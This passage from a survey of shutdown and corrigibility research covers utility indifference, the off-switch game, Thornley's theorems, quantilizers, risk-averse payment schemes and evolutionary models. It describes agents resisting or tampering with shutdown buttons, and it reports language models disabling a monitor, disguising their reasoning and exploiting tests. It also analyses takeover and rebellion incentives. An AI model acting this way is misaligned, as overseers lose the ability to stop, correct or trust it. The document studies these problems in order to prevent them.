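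The failure with successors matters more when agents make copies. An exact copy inherits the whole goal, including the compensation. But under utility indifference, an agent that designs or trains its successor has no reason to put any effort into passing on obedience to the shutdown button. If nine in ten successors happened to inherit this obedience in each generation, and no line of descent ever regained it, only about 35% of lines would still have it after ten generations. Pressing the button would then remove the systems that obey and leave the ones that don't, so selection would favour resistance even though the original agent had no wish to resist.

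### Uncertainty about what people want

Another approach makes the agent unsure what people want, without giving it special instructions about shutdown. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person values. As Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

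Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, a good plan goes ahead and a bad one doesn't, which is worth 6 on average. The robot leaves the off-switch alone because the person knows whether the plan is good and the robot doesn't.

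This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable. In the example, deferring is better than acting only if the person judges correctly more than 60% of the time. If the robot were 90% sure of its plan, the person would have to be right more than 90% of the time. People can also seem less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, and someone who finds them impossible to compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot that assumes there is always a best answer will mistake this for irrationality, and so have less reason to defer.

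Soares and colleagues had already argued that this kind of uncertainty is not enough. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's "internal satisfaction", expecting to be able to complain if it does something alarming. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people by turning it off.

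*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this worry with a simple game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. Only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those of the safe action and shutting down, so nothing the person says can change the robot's choice. The person loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. No game can gain more than 2, so the person would do better not to use the robot.

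Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown instruction lets the person tell it to take the safe action, and switch it off if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where its off-switch works if it can. Carey argued that people need a shutdown button when everything else has failed, so the button shouldn't depend on the rest of the design being correct. It would be safer if the button depended only on one small part that engineers had checked.

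The philosopher Sven Neth also challenged the off-switch result in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). But Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), still finds some merit in the basic idea. Thorstad argues that an urgent request to stop is good evidence that continuing might be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disasters should take it seriously. That seems right for an agent whose values are roughly correct. Carey's faulty robot is different because it has the value of the risky action backwards, and no request can correct that error.

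*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a defending agent that faces an adversary, such as a program protecting a computer network from an attacker. The defender might damage important systems while fighting off the attack, so its owners want it to ask before acting. It can choose one of two moves itself, or let a person see the adversary's move and then choose. If the person is perfectly rational and on its side, the defender has reason to ask as long as it is unsure which move is better. If the person chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone. If the person always chooses the worse move, the defender never asks.

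Dable-Heath and colleagues expect defenders to ask for advice less often as the numbers of adversaries and possible moves grow, because an imperfect person's advice is then less informative. In a separate game with two robots that could get in each other's way, they found cases where a robot became less willing to accept supervision as the supervisor became more rational. Their model also leaves out the time it takes to ask. In the earlier example, deferring was worth 6 and acting at once was worth 2, so the robot would act at once if the delay reduced the value of deferring by more than 4, which could easily happen against a fast-moving rival.

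### Thornley's theorems

Instead of proposing another goal, Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked which agents will interfere with a shutdown button. The agent in his first theorem can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The theorem has six premises, which in plain terms are:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
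- It predicts what would follow from each action at least one step ahead, and chooses accordingly.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability shifting from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
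- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

Any such agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and any that prefers a press will try to cause one. The proof relies on the fact that tampering in this setting changes only the chance of a press, so the agent gets more of what it prefers without giving up anything else.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such an agent is hard to create. The theorem adds a premise called completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it may discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short or a long run before shutdown. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. There are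 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent were indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it would have to prefer a long run with 5 facts to the short run with 3. Applying this reasoning to all the pairs shows that the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want shutdown to come either earlier or later.

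In practice, tampering with a button takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. Thornley's third theorem concerns agents patient enough to give something up now for a larger gain later. If the fact-finder would give up one fact today to find three more tomorrow, and likes an ordinary two-day run at least as much as shutdown after the first day, it must prefer the run with the sacrifice to shutdown. It would therefore give up one of today's facts to keep running. If it preferred shutdown to the ordinary run, similar reasoning shows that it would give something up to be shut down. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up to prevent or cause shutdown, and people generally want patient agents because they can carry out long plans.

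Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that the premises describe the dangerous cases. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than drop it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to do so. Thornley's setting doesn't include a request to stop. Once someone asks it to stop, an agent that cares about human preferences may well mind tampering with the button, contrary to the third premise.

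Thornley thinks it would be hard to rely on an aversion to button manipulation. The concept is complicated, and developers can't yet predict or explain their systems well enough to know that they have trained in an aversion that is both strong and general. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train it in only if the agent otherwise cared so little about people that it would ignore urgent warnings of a catastrophe. Thornley's theorems show that competence alone won't make an agent that satisfies their premises leave its button alone, but they don't establish that AI systems will care that little about people.

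Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that works perfectly in training. They concluded that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a situation unlike any in training, because many of those functions will favour some other option. Thorstad thinks their argument ignores how well current AI systems generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen an albino snake.

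### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley proposes giving up completeness, so that the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finder would still prefer a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but it would have no preference between any long run and any short one.

Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds a small bonus, but someone who can't compare a career in medicine with one in music may still be unable to choose after a small pay rise. The second theorem rules out widespread indifference between runs of different lengths, but not a general inability to compare them.

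According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to train this pattern into agents that collect coins in a small grid. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths of the game:

neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two possible game lengths, neutrality is highest, at 1, when the agent chooses each half the time. The usefulness score compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

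Thorstad argues that these scores leave out a large safety tax. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press it, because the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the short game leaves time for one coin, the ordinary agent collects 2 coins and the neutral agent averages 1.5, yet both get full marks for usefulness because each does as well as possible in the time it has. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

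Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The importance of this difference depends on the job. If people decide how long a system runs, its lack of interest in running longer may matter little. But a warehouse robot that charges its battery only half the time would serve its owner poorly. The safety tax arises because the agent treats every way of running longer alike, including those the owner wants.

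Benavoli and colleagues instead propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over everything else, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh disobeying it. This gives the agent a clear ranking once someone tells it to stop. Giving the same priority to preserving its ability to shut down would be riskier. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent which protected that ability above everything else might spend huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

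### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to avoid the safety tax with a method that turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. Hudson first posted the paper in 2025. It treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal, and it covers only updates that arrive through channels the developers have designated. There are three steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates. It then has no reason to pay for another way of preventing them.
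2. Score each action by how well it would serve the original goal in the long run if the agent refused updates. Then have the agent choose whichever action has the highest score now, without planning for future scores.
3. Give the action that same score whether or not the agent actually refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

As a formula, where the bonus δ is greater than zero:

reward for an action = predicted value of the action if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

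In the earlier example, continuing to run is worth 10 and blocking the button subtracts 1. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting shutdown, the agent gets 10.1 for leaving the button alone and accepting, 10 for leaving it alone and refusing, 9.1 for blocking it and accepting, and 9 for blocking it and refusing. It therefore leaves the button alone and accepts. It also has no reason to build the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because the score is calculated as if the agent would refuse the resulting shutdown, so the arm can't raise it.

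Hudson proved that the transformed goal leads to the same performance as the original until the first request for an update. The theorem assumes that the original goal puts no value on its own survival and that the same action has the same results whichever goal the agent holds. In practice, people may treat a corrigible agent differently, but Hudson expects them to cooperate with it more.

This doesn't contradict Thorstad's example, because the two methods treat running time differently. Hudson's agent still cares how much it achieves in the long run, so it would charge its battery or pay to extend a game if the limit wasn't a designated shutdown. But the theorem shows "no performance loss" only relative to an agent that can refuse updates, and both agents plan as if they could refuse. Hudson's agent may therefore not make the best use of the time people give it. If operators have scheduled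 a shutdown for five o'clock, it might start a long job at five to five because its score assumes that it will finish, while an agent that planned around the shutdown would do something shorter.

The basic transformation also has the same problem with successors as utility indifference. If actions are scored as though the agent will refuse updates, software that ignores the button still scores 10.1, while obedient software scores 10. Hudson's extension also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, and adds a large penalty for creating any that aren't corrigible. This works in the model, but it assumes that developers already know which actions create such agents. Hudson suggests that in the short term they could penalise training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But an agent might find other ways to produce a successor, and an incomplete list of penalised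 actions would recreate the problem that Soares and colleagues saw with penalties.

Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross tiles that might trigger a shutdown, and it could press buttons to disable them. It was meant to disable only the unauthorised tiles and accept a shutdown from the authorised ones. Agents trained with the transformation did this at a high rate. Agents trained in other ways almost never did, including those that Hudson had hard-coded to accept authorised updates or rewarded for updates. In the other world, agents collected fruit, and picking certain pieces triggered an update to their goal. The transformation came closest to the intended behaviour, but large rewards for updates worked about as well.

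In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to do so. When the instructions mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions gave them the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still exploited the tests in 92% of cases, so they were easier to stop but no more honest about the task. Because Hudson changed only the instructions, the result shows that these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but not that training would instil one.

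### Selected habits and the cost of obedience

All these proofs concern agents that compare outcomes, or at least act as if they do. But a company's AI agent might advise against an easy off-switch out of a habit that training selected, without comparing shutdown with anything. There would then be no calculation for compensation to change, and uncertainty about what people want would not make the agent defer to them.

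But Thornley's theorems don't rule out a system that stops on request out of habit. Such a system may have no preferences about the shutdown button, so the theorems give no reason to expect it to tamper with the button. They also don't show that the habit will last in an unfamiliar situation or carry over to the next version.

Developers can use a corrigible goal as the reward in training. Hudson expects this to shape a system's habits even if the system isn't really pursuing a goal, because training would always reward accepting an update more than refusing it and would never reinforce giving something up to avoid one. The method would then work by selection, since it changes which behaviour survives training. After release, however, customers and companies decide which systems to keep, and they may reward something else.

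Carey and Everitt also define a standard called shutdown instructability, which is more useful here than the methods they analysed. It describes what a system does, so it applies whether the behaviour comes from reasoning, training or selection. The system must be obedient in their strict sense and ensure that people ask for shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse for them. It must also be cautious, meaning that people can shut it down without ending up, on average, below some neutral level. They added caution because an agent could obey every instruction and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

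Hendrycks's embedded system could fail this condition without disobeying anyone. Suppose a system does its owner 5 units of harm, but removing it would do 20. Even if the system deferred completely, as in the off-switch game, a rational owner would leave it running. Making agents defer to people does not stop selection for systems that would do more harm if removed than if left running.

Selection affects these methods most directly through the safety tax. Thornley points out that if developers can build shutdownable agents only by making them less useful, some may choose useful ones that aren't shutdownable. In Thorstad's game, the ordinary agent collects 2 coins and the neutral agent averages 1.5. If customers pay per coin collected, they will buy more of the ordinary agents, and developers will make more copies of them. The tax then lowers the neutral agents' fitness, and they may disappear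 even though the ordinary agents never tried to outlast them.

A corrigible agent with no safety tax would therefore be especially valuable in a competitive market, where developers might not accept even a small tax. But fitness also depends on how long people keep a system. An agent that accepts shutdown stops running when operators ask, while one that refuses may keep running. If a company replaces each obedient system with an obedient successor, the obedient lineage loses nothing. If the systems spread by themselves, each attempted shutdown removes only the obedient ones. Hudson's theorem does not cover this loss, because it compares performance only up to the first shutdown request.

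## Formal results on agents with bounded objectives

A corrigible agent may still try to achieve as much as it can until someone stops it. A bounded objective limits how much the agent tries to achieve, how hard it optimises, how long it pursues the goal or how large its side effects can be, so that it has less to gain from staying switched on or gathering resources.

### Limits on the amount

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it makes at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its plan has a 0.99 chance of success. A spare factory and a guarded power supply would raise the chance to 0.999, which adds 0.009 to its expected utility. The agent has no other use for the money, so it pays for both. A further precaution might raise the chance to 0.9999, which adds another 0.0009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. The cap removes the agent's reason to make a 101st paperclip, but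 the agent still values resources and survival, as did Bostrom's agent, which kept counting its 32 paperclips.

A designer could also penalize the agent for the resources it uses. If each round of precautions carries a penalty of 0.001 in utility, the agent takes the round that adds 0.009 and skips the one that adds 0.0009. The restraint then comes from the penalty, which the designer has to set correctly for every resource the agent might want.

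Another idea is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that such agents may be as dangerous as maximisers. A maximiser produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function. A satisficer that can edit its own code could therefore reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser, which may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

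A reader gave an example in which the satisficer can reach its threshold, an expected 9 paperclips, only by rewriting itself. It enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9 and then, if it declines, 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would wait for the 10, so it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

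Other readers objected that an agent could choose its whole strategy before the toss and plan to decline the 9, but it would then already be acting like a maximiser. Another suggestion was to put the threshold inside the utility function, so that more than 9 paperclips count as 9. This agent gains nothing from removing its cap, but it still maximises a capped goal and uses resources to gain extra certainty.

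Armstrong showed that becoming a maximiser is often one of a satisficer's acceptable plans, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests. A satisficer whose current plan already reaches the threshold has no need to rewrite itself, so safety depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, and the definition of a satisficer leaves that open. A satisficer might also build a maximising helper to gather resources, and the helper could carry on after the satisficer had reached its threshold.

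### Limits on the strength of optimisation

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason to limit how well an agent can optimise. In their model, people's preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximises an approximation. They contrast two robots that know nothing about what people want. One runs an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary score, so it rearranges the world into whatever scores highest. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between the two robots' levels of performance.

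Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed goal that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. A cap doesn't by itself exempt an agent from this result, because a capped goal still scores outcomes. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise argues for a limit on optimisation, because developers can't reliably specify or instil training pressures that would counteract the drives toward self-preservation and resource-seeking.

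Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit of this kind called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* (the top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer), and picks one of these at random according to the weights.

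Let γ(a) be the probability of action *a* under ordinary behaviour, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have probabilities that add up to *q*. Dividing them by *q* makes them add up to 1, and every other action gets zero, so:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

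expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of ordinary behaviour) / q

If an ordinary employee does $50 of harm per task on average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most $500 on average and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $5,000. If people would seize a data centre in one of every million attempts at a task, the 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one of every 100,000, while a maximiser does so every time if seizing the data centre scores highest.

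MIRI notes that quantilizers may also answer Armstrong's argument that building a maximiser can be an excellent way to satisfice. A quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is rare among ordinary actions. This protection weakens as more people hand their work to AI agents that optimise hard, because a quantilizer that imitates people will do the same.

The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the agent's score are harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that the guarantee fails if these effects can also be benefits of unlimited size. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden good and half do 100 units of hidden harm, so the average harm is zero. If the harmful actions score slightly higher, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only those and does 100 units of harm, although the guarantee would limit its expected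 harm to twice the ordinary average, which is still zero.

Carey tested quantilizers in three games with flawed scores. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, so an agent trained to maximise the score parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and it fell over. In the third, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers at the real task in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation of human players only in the hopping game, and only when *q* was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied.

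The bound also weakens as plans get longer if the quantilizer chooses each step separately. For a 0.1-quantilizer, it grows tenfold with every step. Suppose each step of a ten-step plan is something one person in ten would do. An ordinary person would complete the whole plan about once in ten billion attempts, but the quantilizer might complete it every time. Choosing among whole plans avoids this problem but requires a distribution of ordinary plans.

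How to train a quantilizer remains an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Some existing methods come close. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a way of choosing among a language model's possible answers that keeps each answer's probability within a fixed multiple of its probability under a reference model. Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving away from a reference model during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that such a penalty limits how much more often the model games its reward, but doesn't guarantee correct answers. Staying close to the reference model offers little protection if that model already cheats, for example, 30% of the time.

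### Deadlines, side effects and Omohundro's proposals

A time limit makes an agent ignore whatever happens after a deadline, which weakens the chess robot's reason to guard its plug. With 1,000 future games at stake, the robot would give up almost 200 to avoid a one-in-five chance of shutdown. If it counts only the 20 games it could win by tomorrow, that chance of shutdown would lose it 4 games on average, fewer than the 10 it would lose by guarding the plug. But the robot also has no reason to clean up after itself, because a program it starts today could keep taking over computers for years after the deadline without affecting its score.

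An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward for changing the world, usually measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This discourages the agent from seizing resources it doesn't need, but it can also reward the agent for undoing the benefits of its task. If a medical agent cures a patient who would otherwise have died, the patient's survival counts as a large change, and the agent could reduce its penalty by making sure the patient dies anyway.

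Omohundro similarly argued that an agent can get around rules that forbid bad behaviours one at a time. If designers make the chess robot averse to standing within ten feet of a cash machine, it can rob people from just outside that distance. If they forbid it to take things by force, it can hire someone else to do so.

Omohundro proposed starting with tightly limited systems. Such a system would place little value on resources outside a fixed pool and high value on shutting down gracefully in specified circumstances. It would need human approval to change itself, and it might run only on particular hardware, for a set time and with a fixed energy budget. He called this scaffolding, after the temporary supports used in construction, because the limited systems would help people design and test less limited ones. He accepted that the limited systems would be less powerful and less able to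 deal creatively with surprises.

These values have to be present from the beginning because a rational agent usually resists changes to its goals. Omohundro allowed that an agent facing destruction might accept a change that preserved some of its goals, and that a very poor agent might accept a change in return for payment.

### Agents that prefer a safe payment

Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill also propose paying AI systems, though for cooperation. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) sets out their plan to train agents for which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Their example uses this utility function, where *w* is the agent's wealth in dollars:

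u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The agent's utility never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes. The agent prefers $40 for certain, which has a utility of 0.33, to a coin flip for $100, which has an expected utility of 0.32. Even a coin flip for the whole universe is worth only as much to the agent as $69 for certain.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of taking over the world and believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it what they promise. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. A promise of $394 has a slightly higher expected utility, so the agent cooperates. Spread over time, the payment is about 10 cents a day. An agent that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe, even if it were sure of being paid.

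The payment works only if the agent thinks it more likely to be paid than to succeed in rebelling. If it is 95% sure of taking over and 90% sure of being paid, no offer is high enough, because even an infinite payment has an expected value of only 0.9 of the agent's maximum utility. As in the paperclip example, a bounded agent stops caring about larger amounts but still cares about its chance of success. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose the method for AI systems whose rebellion could plausibly fail, and suggest paying them to help align more powerful ones. An agent that is too risk-averse may also prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a less certain payment of $394.

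Developers can't train a system on real chances to take over the world, so caution learned on small gambles has to carry over to much larger ones. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model on low-stakes choices and tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes. It chose the safe option 2.45% of the time before training and between 46% and 67% afterwards, depending on the method. Its general abilities did not drop significantly. Even the best method left about a third of choices unsafe or too cautious.

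In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to match a written description of a risk-averse character. Two Gemma models learned it much more readily than two Qwen models. But when the question format changed, the best Qwen versions chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on example answers. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of risk aversion. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, and their inclination to seek power changed only modestly. The choices were hypothetical, so they can't show what a model would do with a real chance to escape control.

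Leading models already show some caution without this training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of a small gamble's expected value for certainty, and about 15% when the expected value was $10 million. They would therefore value the larger gamble at about $8.5 million, which leaves them far from the $69 agent.

A homeostatic goal is to keep a quantity near a target, so too much is as bad as too little. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on tasks with such goals and reported systematic failures like those of a runaway optimiser. Giving a model a bounded goal therefore doesn't ensure that it behaves like a bounded agent.

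### Bounded agents among unbounded rivals

Rivals can strengthen a bounded agent's own reasons to seek resources. Suppose competitors want the same metal as the agent that makes 100 paperclips, and its chance of success falls from 0.99 to 0.6. Defences and a private stockpile would raise it to 0.95, a gain of 0.35, which is about 39 times what the agent gained from its spare factory. A penalty for acquiring resources that was large enough to restrain the agent when it was alone may now be too small.

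A bound may also make a system less likely to spread. If agents must pay for their own copies, one that stops earning at a fixed sum will make fewer copies than one that keeps earning. Forethought expects risk-averse agents to be extremely reluctant to invest in risky assets, which would make it hard for them to gain power gradually. That reluctance would also make them fall behind less risk-averse agents wherever growth depends on investment. Omohundro's scaffolding has a similar problem, since a developer who removes it early gets a more powerful system than one who waits.

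How much performance quantilizing loses depends on how unusual the best plans are. If ordinary plans score evenly between 0 and 100, the top tenth averages 95, so a 0.1-quantilizer scores only about 5% less than a maximizer. But if one plan in a thousand scores 10,000, the quantilizer picks it only once in a hundred tries and averages about 194. Customers who care about such rare successes will choose the maximizer.

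Quantilizers can also drift over generations if developers use each one's behaviour as the ordinary behaviour for its successor. Each version stays within its own bound, but the effects of selection accumulate. With *q* at 0.1, the limit on harm is 10 times the human level in the first generation, 100 times in the second and 1,000 times in the third.

Competition can also change how an agent treats risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) models agents that must stop when their resources run out, and finds that this can make them more or less willing to take risks than their owners want. For example, an owner of a thousand trading agents might want each to take a bet with a good average return, but an agent that would be bankrupt after one loss has reason to refuse it.

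Rivals might also try to bribe a risk-averse agent. Thornley and MacAskill reply that such an agent cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay $394 and an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, it will refuse even if the outsider offers the whole universe. But anyone the agent trusts can bribe it cheaply. A 99% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for the developers' offer.

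Changes to the environment could help bounded agents. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others penalise an agent for being a maximiser, because becoming one might then lower its expected utility. Developers can also arrange payments so that an agent cautious with its own money takes sensible risks with theirs, as hedge funds do with traders. If the developers, rather than the agent's savings, determine how many copies of it exist, its caution about its own wealth need not reduce that number.

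A bound also doesn't make an agent less competitive when people don't want more than the bound allows. An agent that books a suitable hotel room and then stops loses no customers to one that keeps searching all night. A bound can even be an advantage when extra optimisation mostly exploits mistakes in the score, as in Carey's games, where the quantilizers beat the maximisers at the real task. Customers who judged the agents by the real task would buy the quantilizers, but those who saw only the flawed score could easily prefer the maximisers.

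## Mathematical models of natural selection among AI systems

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such pessimistic conclusions about AI evolution from verbal arguments alone. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and that building one might reveal some way to avoid the worst outcomes. He thought Hendrycks had neglected two facts that any such model should include. First, people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI systems will evolve to please people, at least early on. Second, people can offer AI systems contracts that reward good work, as they do with employees.

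Researchers have since built several models in which people's choices affect which AI systems spread. These models don't include Cowen's contracts, because their AI systems don't weigh offers or reason about survival. The systems pass on whatever behaviour they have, so the models describe the selection route and are of little use for studying the reasoning route.

### How quickly a minority takes over

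Suppose obedient AI systems, which shut down when asked, grow by 5% a period, while systems that resist shutdown grow by 10%. If 1% of systems resist at the start, there are 99 obedient systems for each resister. That ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each period, so the resisters reach half the population after *t* periods, where:

(1.10 / 1.05)^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.05) ≈ 99 periods

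If a period is a month, this takes a little over eight years. A regulator could remove the resisters' advantage with a levy of about 4.5% on their growth factor, lowering it from 1.10 to 1.05. A smaller levy would only slow their spread. At 3%, the resisters still reach half the population, but only after about 286 periods.

The levy also has to fall on the right systems. The regulator needs a levy of about 5.6% if it misjudges 10% of systems of each kind, and about 11% if it misjudges 30%. If it guesses at random, no levy can remove the advantage, because the levy slows both kinds equally. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could maintain such a policy, but even a singleton would have to tell the two kinds apart. An agent-side remedy with no safety tax would need no levy.

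### Markets that can't read the code

In October 2023, six months after Cowen's complaint, his blog published the abstract of an economic model in a post titled *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). The full paper of the same name (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine installs its own software on the machines it makes, and that software sets how many copies a machine makes before it switches to consumer goods. People own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any machine.

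In this model, machines need replacing after each round of production. The efficient kind makes one copy of itself and spends the rest of its electricity on things people want. If a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy, and buyers can read its code, the market can price its copies at zero. A firm that owns such a machine would then lose money by running it long enough to make the extra copies, so the firm cuts the electricity and the type doesn't spread.

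Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient economy can be evolutionarily stable in this case. Readable code is not enough by itself, though. Prices must also differ between kinds of machine, because otherwise firms wouldn't care which kind they ran, and the machines that make extra copies would take over.

But if buyers have only a noisy measurement of how many copies a machine makes, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. Ely and Szentes prove that this holds for any imperfect measurement, however accurate.

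A made-up example shows why. Suppose measurements are off by at most 0.1 copies, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. Buyers scrap all the copies from any machine whose reading is too high to have come from an efficient one. A machine that makes 1.03 copies gets such a reading 4.5% of the time, so it leaves 1.03 × 0.955 = 0.98 copies on average and its kind dies out. As deviations get smaller, the risk of detection falls faster than the advantage, so a machine that makes 1.01 copies gets such a reading only 0.5% of the time. It leaves 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies on average, and its kind spreads.

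This depends on large measurement errors being rare, which Ely and Szentes assume. If every error up to the limit were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine that makes 1.01 copies 5% of the time, and it would die out too. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the takeover takes. In the example, machines that make 1.01 copies need about 930 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. If the measurement were ten times as accurate, the fastest-spreading deviation would need about 92,000 generations. Better monitoring may therefore be very valuable even though it can't make the efficient economy stable.

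In one respect, the model counts against agent-side remedies. Machines running the efficient software never resist being unplugged, so the remedy works, but the economy still loses that software through copying errors. Nobody corrects these errors because Ely and Szentes assume that people can't modify the software, whereas the breeders in Boudry's account would modify it. A developer who reinstalls the original software in every generation doesn't have to catch each small deviation in the market.

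### When selection favours helping people

The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when selection would make this true.

The model follows AI lineages whose copies share weights and infrastructure. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts three months to a year. An aligned copy uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to make more copies. "Aligned" describes only a copy's behavior, so an aligned copy need not care about anyone.

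A failure such as a flaw in the shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown occasionally hits a whole lineage at once. People then restore some of the copies, and the lineage may be able to restore some itself. People can also reward copies in normal times with data, hardware or money. They help an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their help.

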